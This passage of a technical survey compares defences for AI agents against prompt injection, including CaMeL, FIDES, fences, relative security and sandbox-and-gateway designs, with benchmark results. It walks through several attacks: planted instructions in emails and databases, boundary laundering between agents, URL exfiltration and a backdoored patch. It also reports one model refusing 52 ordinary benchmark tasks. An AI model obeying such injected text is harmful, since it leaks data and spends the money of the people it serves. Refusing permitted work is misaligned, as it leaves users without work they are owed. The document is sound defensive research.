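| High expressiveness | A shell in a sealed container, with no network and no credentials | A shell with the company's production credentials |
| Low expressiveness | refund(order, fraction, reason), on the sender's own orders | delete_account(customer), on any customer |

A quick review could miss the delete operation because it has a type and takes only one argument. With 50,000 customers, each call carries under 16 bits, slightly more than the refund tool's 12. A 500-character input to the sealed shell carries 3,285 bits, but at worst it ruins the shell's own container.

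The authority of a typed operation depends on which arguments it accepts. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to raise a rent payment to 1,200, while text hidden in its files asks it to redirect a different standing payment to an attacker. Both requests use the same typed tool. For each of 97 such tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and weighted each call by the harm it could do. A list of permitted tool names allowed 36% of these calls by weight. When they also fixed the arguments, using the benchmark's own answers, the list allowed 0.2% but blocked about 9% of the calls that the tasks needed.

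Agents often don't choose the narrower tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time.

Now suppose the shop lets its refund agent write programs whose only outside operation is refund(). One program can refund 200 orders in a loop, which would otherwise take 200 separate calls. The program can't reach any final state that those calls couldn't, so the agent is faster but has no more authority. A monitor that capped the agent at ten requests a day would now have to cap refunds instead, because one request might contain 200 of them.

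Expressive tools can also help an agent gain permissions that nobody meant to give it. An agent with a shell can search its container for a forgotten password or a security flaw. Expressiveness and permissions are therefore separate only as long as the sandbox is secure.

### Code, custom commands and a fixed pipeline

In early 2024, many agents requested one tool at a time, in JSON or a set text format. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeAct, a design in which models write Python instead. A Python program can apply a tool to every item on a list, store the results and pass them to another tool, all in one request. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, code gave the best success rate for 12 of 17 models. One version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer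 turns with code. Weak models gained little, and no model with downloadable weights solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

A few months later, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent* that a plain shell was a poor interface for the models of the time. They gave GPT-4 Turbo custom commands: a viewer that shows up to 100 lines of a file, a search that returns at most 50 results, and an editor that rejects changes with certain errors, such as bad syntax. The model fixed 18.0% of the 300 software issues in SWE-bench Lite with these commands, compared with 11.0% with only a shell. In the shell, models wasted steps moving between folders, got long lists of irrelevant matches and received no warning after a bad edit.

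The custom commands helped only if they were well designed. When the search tool showed matches one at a time, the agent tended to look through all of them, and its score fell to 12.0%, below the 15.7% it scored with no special search tool. SWE-agent also kept the ordinary shell commands available, so its advantage came from a more convenient interface rather than different permissions.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) went further and removed the model's choice of what to do next. Its fixed pipeline prompts a model to find the relevant files, then the functions, then the lines to edit. The model writes several possible fixes and tests that reproduce the bug, and the pipeline uses those tests and the project's existing ones to select a fix. It solved 32.0% of the same 300 issues at $0.70 per issue, the best result among open-source systems at the time.

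Agentless fixes the order of the steps but doesn't restrict everything the model writes in them. The pipeline runs tests that the model wrote, and a test can be any program. Without a sandbox, those tests could delete files or send them elsewhere, even though the model never chooses its next step. Freedom to plan is therefore separate from both expressiveness and authority.

### Predefined tools against a shell

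By 2026 some models had become good enough with a shell that custom commands could make them perform worse. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a runtime whose parts they could change separately. (This is not the Fan who tested tool calls on competition problems.) They ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on 500 GitHub issues from SWE-Bench Verified and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One version of the runtime offered a shell and seven typed tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and fetching web pages. The other offered only the shell. The table shows success rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

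| Model | GitHub issues, all tools | GitHub issues, shell only | Command-line tasks, all tools | Command-line tasks, shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
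| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

Removing the predefined tools raised the largest Nemotron model's success by 3.6 points on GitHub issues and 5.6 on command-line tasks, and cut costs by 53% and 30%. The smallest model did much better with the tools, by 15.0 and 10.1 points.

The small model failed largely because it kept calling tools that the runtime no longer offered. Such calls ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench, and the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15. Its cost in the table is low mostly because its runs ended early. The large model instead did more work with each command. On GitHub issues it made 32% fewer calls, and the median size of its largest edit rose from 18 lines to 54. It also returned to files it had already changed 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6.

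Taking away the tools lowered Mistral's score by 23.2 points on GitHub issues but raised it by 6.7 points on command-line tasks. When the model had every tool, it already used the shell for 72% of its actions on command-line tasks, but only 40% on GitHub issues. Without the tools, it ended a third of its runs on GitHub issues before editing any file. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine which interface works best.

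The predefined tools also came with different instructions, a rule that the agent must read a file before changing it, and automatic checks after some edits. Fan and colleagues say their test can't separate these effects. They ran each setting once per task. The large model's gain on Terminal-Bench was five tasks out of 89, which is not statistically significant, but its gain on GitHub issues and the small model's losses on both benchmarks are significant.

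Both versions of the runtime gave the agent a shell, and they differed in whether it also had simpler tools. The agent could write equally complicated commands in both and had roughly the same authority over the container, so the test doesn't measure the effect of having a shell. Choices unrelated to permissions sometimes mattered more. When models could take in only 32,000 tokens at a time, shortening or summarising old messages raised average success on GitHub issues by 35.7 points.

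### Maximal expressiveness in a closed environment

*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more expressive framework, JAZ, which adds one function, invoke, to Python. Each time a program calls invoke, a language model writes the function's body and Python runs it. That code can call invoke again, which creates a subagent. The agent's instructions and the record of everything it has done are ordinary variables, so its code can search them or pass them to a subagent without retyping them.

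They tested long-term memory on StuLife, a simulated university semester of 1,284 tasks. Of the graded tasks, 207 require a fact the agent saw more than 50 tasks earlier. Since then, the agent has usually read far more text than fits in the model's context window. When the window is 70% full, JAZ prompts the agent to hand the remaining work and the full history to a subagent. With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, this agent passed 69.9% of the 207 tasks. Letta, a specialised memory system, passed 61.8% at more than twice the cost.

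The more informative comparison is with a reduced version of JAZ that could also write any code and create subagents but didn't have its instructions and history as variables. It passed only 32.0%. One exam question depended on a lecture from 497 tasks earlier. The full version, which had by then handed its work to a new subagent 69 times, searched its history for the names in the question and answered correctly. In the reduced version, each agent had to copy its instructions for the next, and after dozens of copies the instructions no longer included the warning that the exam was about fictional material.

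In a second test, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, improved the prompts and tools of its subagents over 417 tasks in AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps. JAZ succeeded on 74.2% of tasks, compared with 71.1% for the reduced version and 69.9% for ACE, a system built for self-improvement. The lead over the reduced version could easily be due to chance, given standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3 points.

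Neither gain came from extra authority. The rules of the experiments allowed the agents to use only the benchmark's own tools, which ruled out resources such as the file system and the Internet. JAZ can also cap an agent's spending, steps and depth of subagents, but those caps limit how much the agent computes, not which effects it can cause. Still, control of nine apps would be a lot of authority if the apps were real. The results show how much more an agent can do with the same permissions, but they don't show that a small set of permissions is enough.

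### Does a shell win because it reaches further?

Let $S(e,a)$ be an agent's success rate with expressiveness $e$ and authority $a$. The tests of CodeAct and JAZ estimate something close to

$$S(e_2, a_1) - S(e_1, a_1),$$

the gain from more expressive requests at the same level of authority. An argument for broader permissions needs a different quantity, $S(e_1, a_2) - S(e_1, a_1)$. A large value of the first says nothing about the second. People who point to the success of shell agents on coding benchmarks as evidence that agents need broad access to a company's systems are mixing up the two. The benchmarks don't show that agents can do without such access either, because their designers put nearly everything a task needs inside the container.

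*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led comparison, complicates this. It tested Opus-4.8 and GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks of office work. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm, Opus scored 44.9% with typed tools alone and 69.4% with a shell alone, while GPT-5.5 scored 45.3% and 67.1%. On APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, Opus scored 7.4 points higher with the shell and GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points higher.

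They also let the models write programs that could call only the typed tools, like the refund program with its loop. If expressiveness explained all of the shell's lead, these programs should have closed much of the gap. On TheAgentCompany, the programs closed about a third of it for Opus and none of it for GPT-5.5. On APEX-Agents, both models scored slightly lower with the programs than with ordinary typed calls.

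Part of the shell's advantage may therefore have come from broader permissions. The researchers wrote the 60 typed tools for TheAgentCompany, while an agent with a shell could send the firm's services any request they would accept. But the shell also came with ordinary programs for searching and analysing files, which a sandbox can provide without outside access. The agents' unfamiliarity with the restricted programs may also have mattered, since only 65% of these programs ran successfully on TheAgentCompany, compared with 92% of shell calls.

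Testing a sixth interface would help to separate these explanations. It would combine a shell that cannot reach the firm's services with typed tools for every change to them. This design is close to the proposal to restrict only actions. Mak and colleagues tested a shell with typed tools, but that shell could also reach the services. They recommend a shell where the owner can isolate it, and programs that call typed tools where security rules require a fixed list.

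### Varying authority alone

A direct experiment would give one model the same shell, instructions and tasks in every run, and change only what outside services accept from it. For example, its credentials might let it only read records in the first run, change the records named in the task in the second, and do anything an employee can in the third. The researchers should take the tasks from a real workload and choose them before writing the permissions. At each permission level, they would record how much work the agent finished, what it cost, and what an attacker could do. Three studies from the second half of 2026 each cover part of this experiment.

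In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 under three levels of permission. The loosest level gave the agent *root* (full administrative control of its machine) and open network access. The middle level removed only root. The strictest also limited the network to a list of approved sites and made most of the file system read-only. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and discovered them when commands failed.

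Under the strictest level, every agent did worse. The losses ranged from 7.1 points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Yet 82 of the 89 tasks were still possible. The other seven can explain at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so Claude Sonnet 5 must also have failed at several tasks that it could have completed another way. (Faulty graders on two tasks exaggerate the losses slightly.)

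Losing root accounted for 15.3 of the 18.0 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. The reduced authority did hurt its performance, but that authority was only over the agent's own container, which nobody else depends on. An owner who restricts only external effects can still give the agent root on a disposable machine, although root may make it easier to break out. None of the tasks involved a customer's account or a supplier's payment system, so the study doesn't measure the value of permissions there.

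In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) isolated the effect of authority more strictly by replaying the same requests under different credentials. Five small models worked on 128 simulated tasks involving files, calendars, email and payments, reading text that contained an attacker's instructions. They made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 1,649 of these succeeded under broad credentials. None succeeded under credentials limited to each task's own actions and records, which blocked no permitted requests. Hagverdiyev notes that a correctly enforced limit should let none through. A researcher who knew every task in advance set the limits, and they wouldn't stop an agent from making the same legitimate payment twice.

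The main experiment didn't measure whether the agents finished their work. A small extension measured this on six tasks, using one model with 3 billion parameters. Without an attack, the agent succeeded in 9 of 24 runs with each kind of credential. With an attack, it succeeded in 5 of 24 runs with broad credentials and 6 of 24 with narrow ones. The attacker succeeded in 11 of the runs with broad credentials and none of those with narrow ones. These samples are too small to rule out a large loss of usefulness from narrowing credentials.

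Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence on that loss. They ran their 97 tasks without any attacks, with and without each of five systems that decide which calls an agent may make. Most of these systems use a language model to set or apply the permissions. Progent did not reduce task completion with Sonnet-5 in that role, and reduced it by 5.2 points with the smaller Haiku-4.5. AC4A reduced it by 35.1 and 46.4 points, respectively. The agent doing the work was the same in all four cases, so most of the difference came from how well each system judged which calls a task needed. Such errors are easy to identify in the benchmark because its tasks have known solutions, but a company whose agent does unfamiliar work has no known solutions to check against.

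## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

Suppose the customer whose parcel came nine days late adds a line to the complaint saying that company policy now treats every late parcel as damaged. The refund agent follows it and requests refund(4417, 1.0, DAMAGED). The order belongs to the customer, DAMAGED is an allowed reason code, the shop's policy allows a full refund for damaged goods, and the amount fits within the daily cap. The request passes every check, and the shop pays twice what it owes. A narrow type limits what a request can contain, but it doesn't stop the customer's text from influencing which valid request the agent makes.

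A designer can go further and restrict which text may influence which action. The carrier's tracking records show whether a parcel was late, so the shop doesn't have to rely on the customer's message. If ordinary code sets the refund fraction from those records, nothing in the message can change it. For a cracked lid, though, the message is the only evidence, so it has to influence the refund, and the shop can only limit that influence.

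One way to restrict an agent's actions is to fix its plan (the sequence of actions it may take) based only on the user's request, before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written.

### One email task under CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line, records where each value came from, and checks the owner's policies before each tool call.

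Suppose the shop's manager asks an assistant to summarise the parcel carrier's latest email and send the summary to Dana. The planning model might write:

```
mail = read_latest_email(sender="carrier")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", mail)
send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

The program is complete before any software opens the email. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The interpreter runs the first line, stores the text under the name "mail" and marks it as coming from outside. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the hidden instruction and may well follow it, but it can only return text. On the third line, the interpreter sends that text to Dana, whose name came from the manager. The customer list stays where it is because no line of the program sends it.

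The record of origins matters when an argument comes from untrusted text. If the manager had asked the assistant to reply to whichever contact the email names, the address would come from the quarantined model. The interpreter's record would show that, and a policy could block anything private from being sent there. The interpreter also tracks who may read each value, so a policy can keep text derived from customer records away from anyone who has no right to see them.

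An injection can still make the summary false, for example by claiming that the carrier has new bank details, and Dana may act on it. If the program contains an "if" statement, the email can also determine which branch runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. The attacker can choose among the actions the planning model wrote but can't add new ones.

CaMeL would help the refund agent very little. Its program would read the message, get a reason code from the quarantined model, look up the fraction for that code and issue the refund. A dishonest customer could still get the code DAMAGED. CaMeL would keep the message from triggering a refund on someone else's order, but the account check already does that. CaMeL would be more useful for an assistant with dozens of tools, since any given task doesn't need most of them.

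### Task completion and attacks on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can do useful work while someone attacks them. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office (with email, calendar and files), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. A user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The researchers plant an attacker's instruction, such as an order to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account, where a stranger's text could plausibly appear. Pairing the user tasks in each setting with the attacker's goals there gave 629 test cases at first, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900.

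Ordinary code inspects the simulated inbox or bank account afterwards to determine whether the agent completed its task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. A language model would be a poor judge because the injection might fool it too. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes without attacks, how many it completes under attack with no harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds.

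Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for teams of agents. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator agent, which receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. The division made little difference to ordinary agents, which completed 71.7% of tasks on average, compared with 71.0% in the original version. The table gives the results when every agent in the team ran CaMeL. The researchers set no policies on data, so these results reflect the effect of fixed plans alone.

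| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

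With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also halved the number of tasks completed. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding it brought no measured security gain, and the model completed 13 fewer of the 97 tasks. The protection still has value because a fixed plan holds however an injection is worded, while a model's own resistance may fail. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

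Fable 5's scores are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. It completed 41 of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 38 with it.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their plans, since neither planning model saw the database's contents. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats the orchestrator as its user. The notification agent's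 planning model therefore read the attacker's instruction as part of its task and wrote a program with an extra line emailing the details to the outside address.

They call this *boundary laundering*. They also prove that if agents can freely put tool results into their requests to one another, then for any team of two or more agents with a source of untrusted data, there is some request for which that data changes the team's plan. This resembles the earlier case in which a captured refund agent talked an approver into exceeding the cap, although here every agent follows a supposedly secure design.

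The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving planner reads the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output. Anything that depends on tool output is sent separately as named variables, which the receiving program can use but its planner can't see. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on each model. Task completion fell further, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 42.3% to 26.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

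### Letting a little untrusted text through

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate planning from untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. In the simplest, the *action selector*, a model translates the user's request into one of a few preset actions and never sees the results. Text in the results therefore can't affect the model, but the model also can't respond to what they contain.

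The *map-reduce* pattern gives each document to a separate model, which may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. If an assistant is collecting invoices, a malicious file can get itself wrongly counted as an invoice but can't affect how the assistant treats any other file. *Context minimisation* protects against malicious text in the user's own request. After the agent turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the request so that it can't influence how the model words the answer.

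A fixed plan restricts an agent only as much as the tools in it do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits in advance to two shell commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection can't add a third command, but it can still change the arguments so that the assistant moves sensitive files to a public network drive.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that doesn't require the whole program in advance. The planner chooses one call at a time, and the software attaches two labels to every piece of data: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. A combination of two pieces is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

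$$\{A, B, C\} \cap \{B, C, D\} = \{B, C\}.$$

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable so the planner can keep working without reading it. If the planner needs information from the text, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a declared type. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is such a request and receives one bit, yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and invent a meeting, but can't send the planner an instruction in one bit.

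Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. An ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks, while FIDES with its policies switched on fell for none. The ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, averaged over the four settings, and FIDES completed 50%. An ordinary agent under the same policies, which couldn't hide text in variables, completed only 42%. With o1, a stronger model at reasoning, FIDES's lead over that agent grew from 8 points to 16. (The version they tested didn't enforce the types of the quarantined model's answers.)

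### Relative security

A benchmark can show that certain attacks fail but not that every attack will. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one, although the reported attack success rate for most of them had been near zero. Proving that no attack works requires a definition of security. Noninterference, the test from the section on boundaries, is too strict here as well. An assistant whose job is to answer meeting requests with the user's free hours would fail it, because its replies depend on private data.

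Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*. The reference runs the same plan under the same monitor and starts with the same private data, but its model never obeys untrusted text. A *leak* occurs when an attacker who sends the same text in two runs receives different messages because the private data differed. Let $L$ be the set of all pairs of private data that an attacker can tell apart in this way, using any text they like. The agent is *relatively secure* if

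$$L(\text{real agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference agent}).$$

In Dongol's example Meeting Reply, Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker sends an email that says only "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. This breaks Alice's rule, but the reference agent would have sent the attacker the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. The assistant passes because the injection reveals nothing the attacker couldn't already get.

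In Reset Code, the assistant also holds a password reset code from another task, and the attacker's email asks it to include the code. No email could get the reference agent to send that code, because sending it isn't part of its plan. The assistant therefore fails the test.

The definition has a loophole. Suppose an assistant's job is to tell people whether their guess at a six-digit door code is right, and an injection makes it send the whole code. The assistant still meets the definition, because an attacker could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent. But one guess usually rules out only one code in a million, whereas the injection reveals the code at once. Dongol closes the loophole with a stricter version, *uniform* relative security, which requires a fixed rule for turning the attacker's text into the text the reference agent receives. The guess it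 receives therefore can't depend on the secret.

### Fences

In another of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for fetching web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a URL on the attacker's site that ends with her account number. A *fence* prevents this by revoking the web tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request.

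Dongol proves a general result about fences, which the proof checker Isabelle has verified. If the monitor revokes every tool that an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan and whatever text the model takes for an instruction. The proof depends on several conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected program could instead overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, and the plan's own message would then carry the secret.
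- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so its decision to obey can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's replies.
- The run ends. If it can go on forever, the model must not obey forever.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and can't see refusals. The proof also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next.
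- Trusted software carries out the plan, and every tool call and every read goes through the monitor.

A plan can restrict the agent too late. If it reads an email, then a secret, and only then revokes the sending tool, the model can send the secret before it loses the tool. An agent that handles one message after another also needs its tools back, and returning them is safe only if the model starts a new session with none of the old text in its context. Saved notes defeat this precaution because they carry old text into the new session. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page got an instruction into the long-term memory, which carried it into every later conversation.

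### Approving a tool or an exact call

An owner who needs to keep a tool can require a person's approval each time the agent uses it. How much this helps depends on what the person approves. Suppose Alice's assistant reads an email and drafts a reply, which Alice approves. If her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message says, an injection in the email can make the assistant send her private data to the attacker first. That uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply Alice wanted to send.

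If Alice approves the exact text, an injected message gets through only when it is identical to her reply, so the attacker receives what she meant to send anyway. Sharma and colleagues' results also support fixing the arguments in advance, since listing only tool names let through far more unnecessary calls than listing both names and arguments. An attacker who can time the messages can still learn a little. If the private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected copy arrives one step earlier than the planned one would have, which reveals the match.

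### The reference agent and ideal functionalities

Cryptographers define security in a similar way. To specify a sealed-bid auction, they imagine a perfectly honest auctioneer who takes the bids in private and announces only the winner. This auctioneer is an *ideal functionality*, which defines what the real system should do. Suppose the bidders instead run the auction themselves by exchanging encrypted messages. Their protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it that they couldn't achieve against the auctioneer. Dongol's reference agent likewise defines which disclosures are acceptable without anyone having to list them.

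The reference agent is a weaker standard than the auctioneer. A cryptographer specifies what the auctioneer should do, but the reference agent follows whatever plan the real agent has. If that plan carelessly includes emailing the customer list to a supplier, the reference agent emails it too, and the disclosure counts as intended. Relative security also covers only leaks, whereas the auctioneer must name the right winner as well. Dongol's theory excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as the customer's false claim of damage. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow.

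Cryptographers also don't let the imaginary attacker look at the secret bids when choosing its inputs. The ordinary form of relative security permits something equivalent, which is why the door-code assistant passes. The uniform version is closer to the cryptographic standard.

Unlike some cryptographic definitions, relative security doesn't guarantee that secure parts remain secure when combined. In the account-number example, the agent is secure if it has only the inbox or only the web tool, but it leaks if it has both.

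### What fixed plans cost

A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't make any calls either. Dongol therefore says that task completion needs a separate check. A fence can also make a task impossible. For example, an assistant that must read an email before answering it can't answer once the fence has revoked its sending tool. Dongol also models an assistant that uses CaMeL-style labels and drafts replies from Alice's private notes. It leaks nothing, because the monitor refuses to send any of the replies, including the honest ones.

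The basic difficulty is that some plans have to depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues checked whether each AgentDojo task could be completed with a single sequence of tool calls, whatever the data turned out to be. They found no such sequence for 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, or about 20 of the 97 tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES blocked most of these, as its policy required, because a real bill and a forged one are both untrusted text. AgentDojo may understate the problem. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in which instructions from third parties are sometimes helpful.

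Most of CaMeL's failures in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests happened because the planner wrote the whole program before any data came in. An ordinary agent can make another call when it gets a surprising result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. (A later section covers work whose plan has to change along the way.) The planner also needs each tool's output format in advance, so the researchers added those formats to the tools' descriptions.

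Peters-Gill and colleagues saw another kind of failure on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. An agent that had no data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program that requested it continued without detecting the error. On 112 of these tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. They conclude that stronger models tend to lose less. This is true on average, but Fable 5 lost more here than GPT-4.1, which fell from 81.2% to 64.3%.

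In systems that label data, this problem builds up gradually and is called *label creep*. Once an agent reads something sensitive, everything it produces afterwards carries the sensitive label, and so does everything that other agents make from it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents to find out how much a better arrangement could help. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

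Direct links between agents reduced the spread, because data didn't pass through intermediaries and taint them. Across nine arrangements, the correlation between the density of links and the share of affected calls was as strong as −0.96. Adding agents also helped, but in densely linked teams the number of links to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread further. Even an ideal arrangement, with direct links only between agents that had to share data, didn't eliminate it. The simulation ran no language models, and it counted every call under a sensitive label as a loss, though a real policy would allow many of them. The figures are therefore better for comparing arrangements than for estimating how much work a company would lose.

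Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to remove a label. For example, FIDES uses typed answers, and its policy can treat a yes or no from an untrusted email as safe to act on. The shop could do the same with its five reason codes. A reason code can't contain an instruction, but it can still be false, as when a lamp that arrived intact is reported as broken.

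## Open-ended work in a sandbox with controlled external effects

A fixed plan doesn't help much with debugging, where a programmer reads an error message, guesses the cause, changes a line and runs the program again. An agent can improvise just as freely if it works on a copy that nobody depends on.

In the *sandbox-and-gateway* design, the agent may write and run any program in a disposable environment that contains no credentials for outside systems. A gateway holds the credentials and accepts only a few kinds of result, such as a patch to a program or a new row for a table. The agent has the flexibility of an ordinary shell, but it can act on outside systems only in the ways the gateway accepts.

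### One bug fix, from copy to merge

Suppose the shop's refund software measures lateness by a server clock set to London time. A parcel that reaches a customer in California at 5 p.m. on the promised day counts as a day late. The shop asks a coding agent to fix this.

The runtime starts a new virtual machine and copies in version 812 of the shop's code, with invented customer records and no passwords. The agent runs the existing tests, which all pass, so none of them can cover time zones. It writes a script that simulates 10,000 deliveries and finds that the software also misses some late parcels in Japan. It installs a time-zone library, deletes the wrong folder by mistake and asks for a fresh copy. All of these steps count as reasoning because the boundary is around the sandbox.

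After 40 minutes, the agent calls the gateway's only operation, submit_patch(812, diff, summary). The diff lists the lines to add and remove. The gateway checks that the diff changes only files in the refund folder and does not touch build scripts or editor settings. Without that check, the agent could repeat the escapes that Cohen and colleagues reported, in which trusted programs later ran files an agent had written.

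Next, the gateway applies the patch to its own clean copy of version 812 and runs the shop's tests there. It ignores the agent's test results because the agent controlled the machine that produced them and could have edited the tests. The gateway's tests must run in a second sandbox because they execute the agent's code.

A programmer then reads the 14 changed lines and approves them. The gateway stores a *hash* of the approved text, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any character does, so that nobody can swap in a different patch afterwards. Finally, the gateway merges the patch using its own credentials, and the runtime deletes the virtual machine.

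As long as the sandbox held, an attacker who controlled the agent throughout could do nothing except submit bad patches. But a patch is a program that, once merged, runs with all the authority of the refund software, and fourteen lines of 40 characters can carry up to about 3,700 bits. The attacker might add a condition that pays in full whenever a customer's name ends in two spaces, which no test would catch unless someone had thought to check for it. The shop can't calculate its worst loss from a patch as it could for the refund tool, so it relies heavily on the reviewer.

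### Isolation, network access and credentials

A sandbox can enclose a few programs or a whole simulated computer. With *process isolation*, the agent's programs share the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) with everything else, and the kernel blocks access to forbidden files and network connections. A process sandbox starts quickly, but a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs under a program called a hypervisor, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor.

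Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares three of the company's arrangements.

| Product | Isolation | What a compromised agent could damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution in claude.ai | A container on Anthropic's servers, deleted after each session | The container | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Process isolation on the user's machine | The project folder | Users must understand shell commands to judge exceptions |
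| Claude Cowork, for general office work | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | The folders that the user shares | A slower start, and security software can't see inside |

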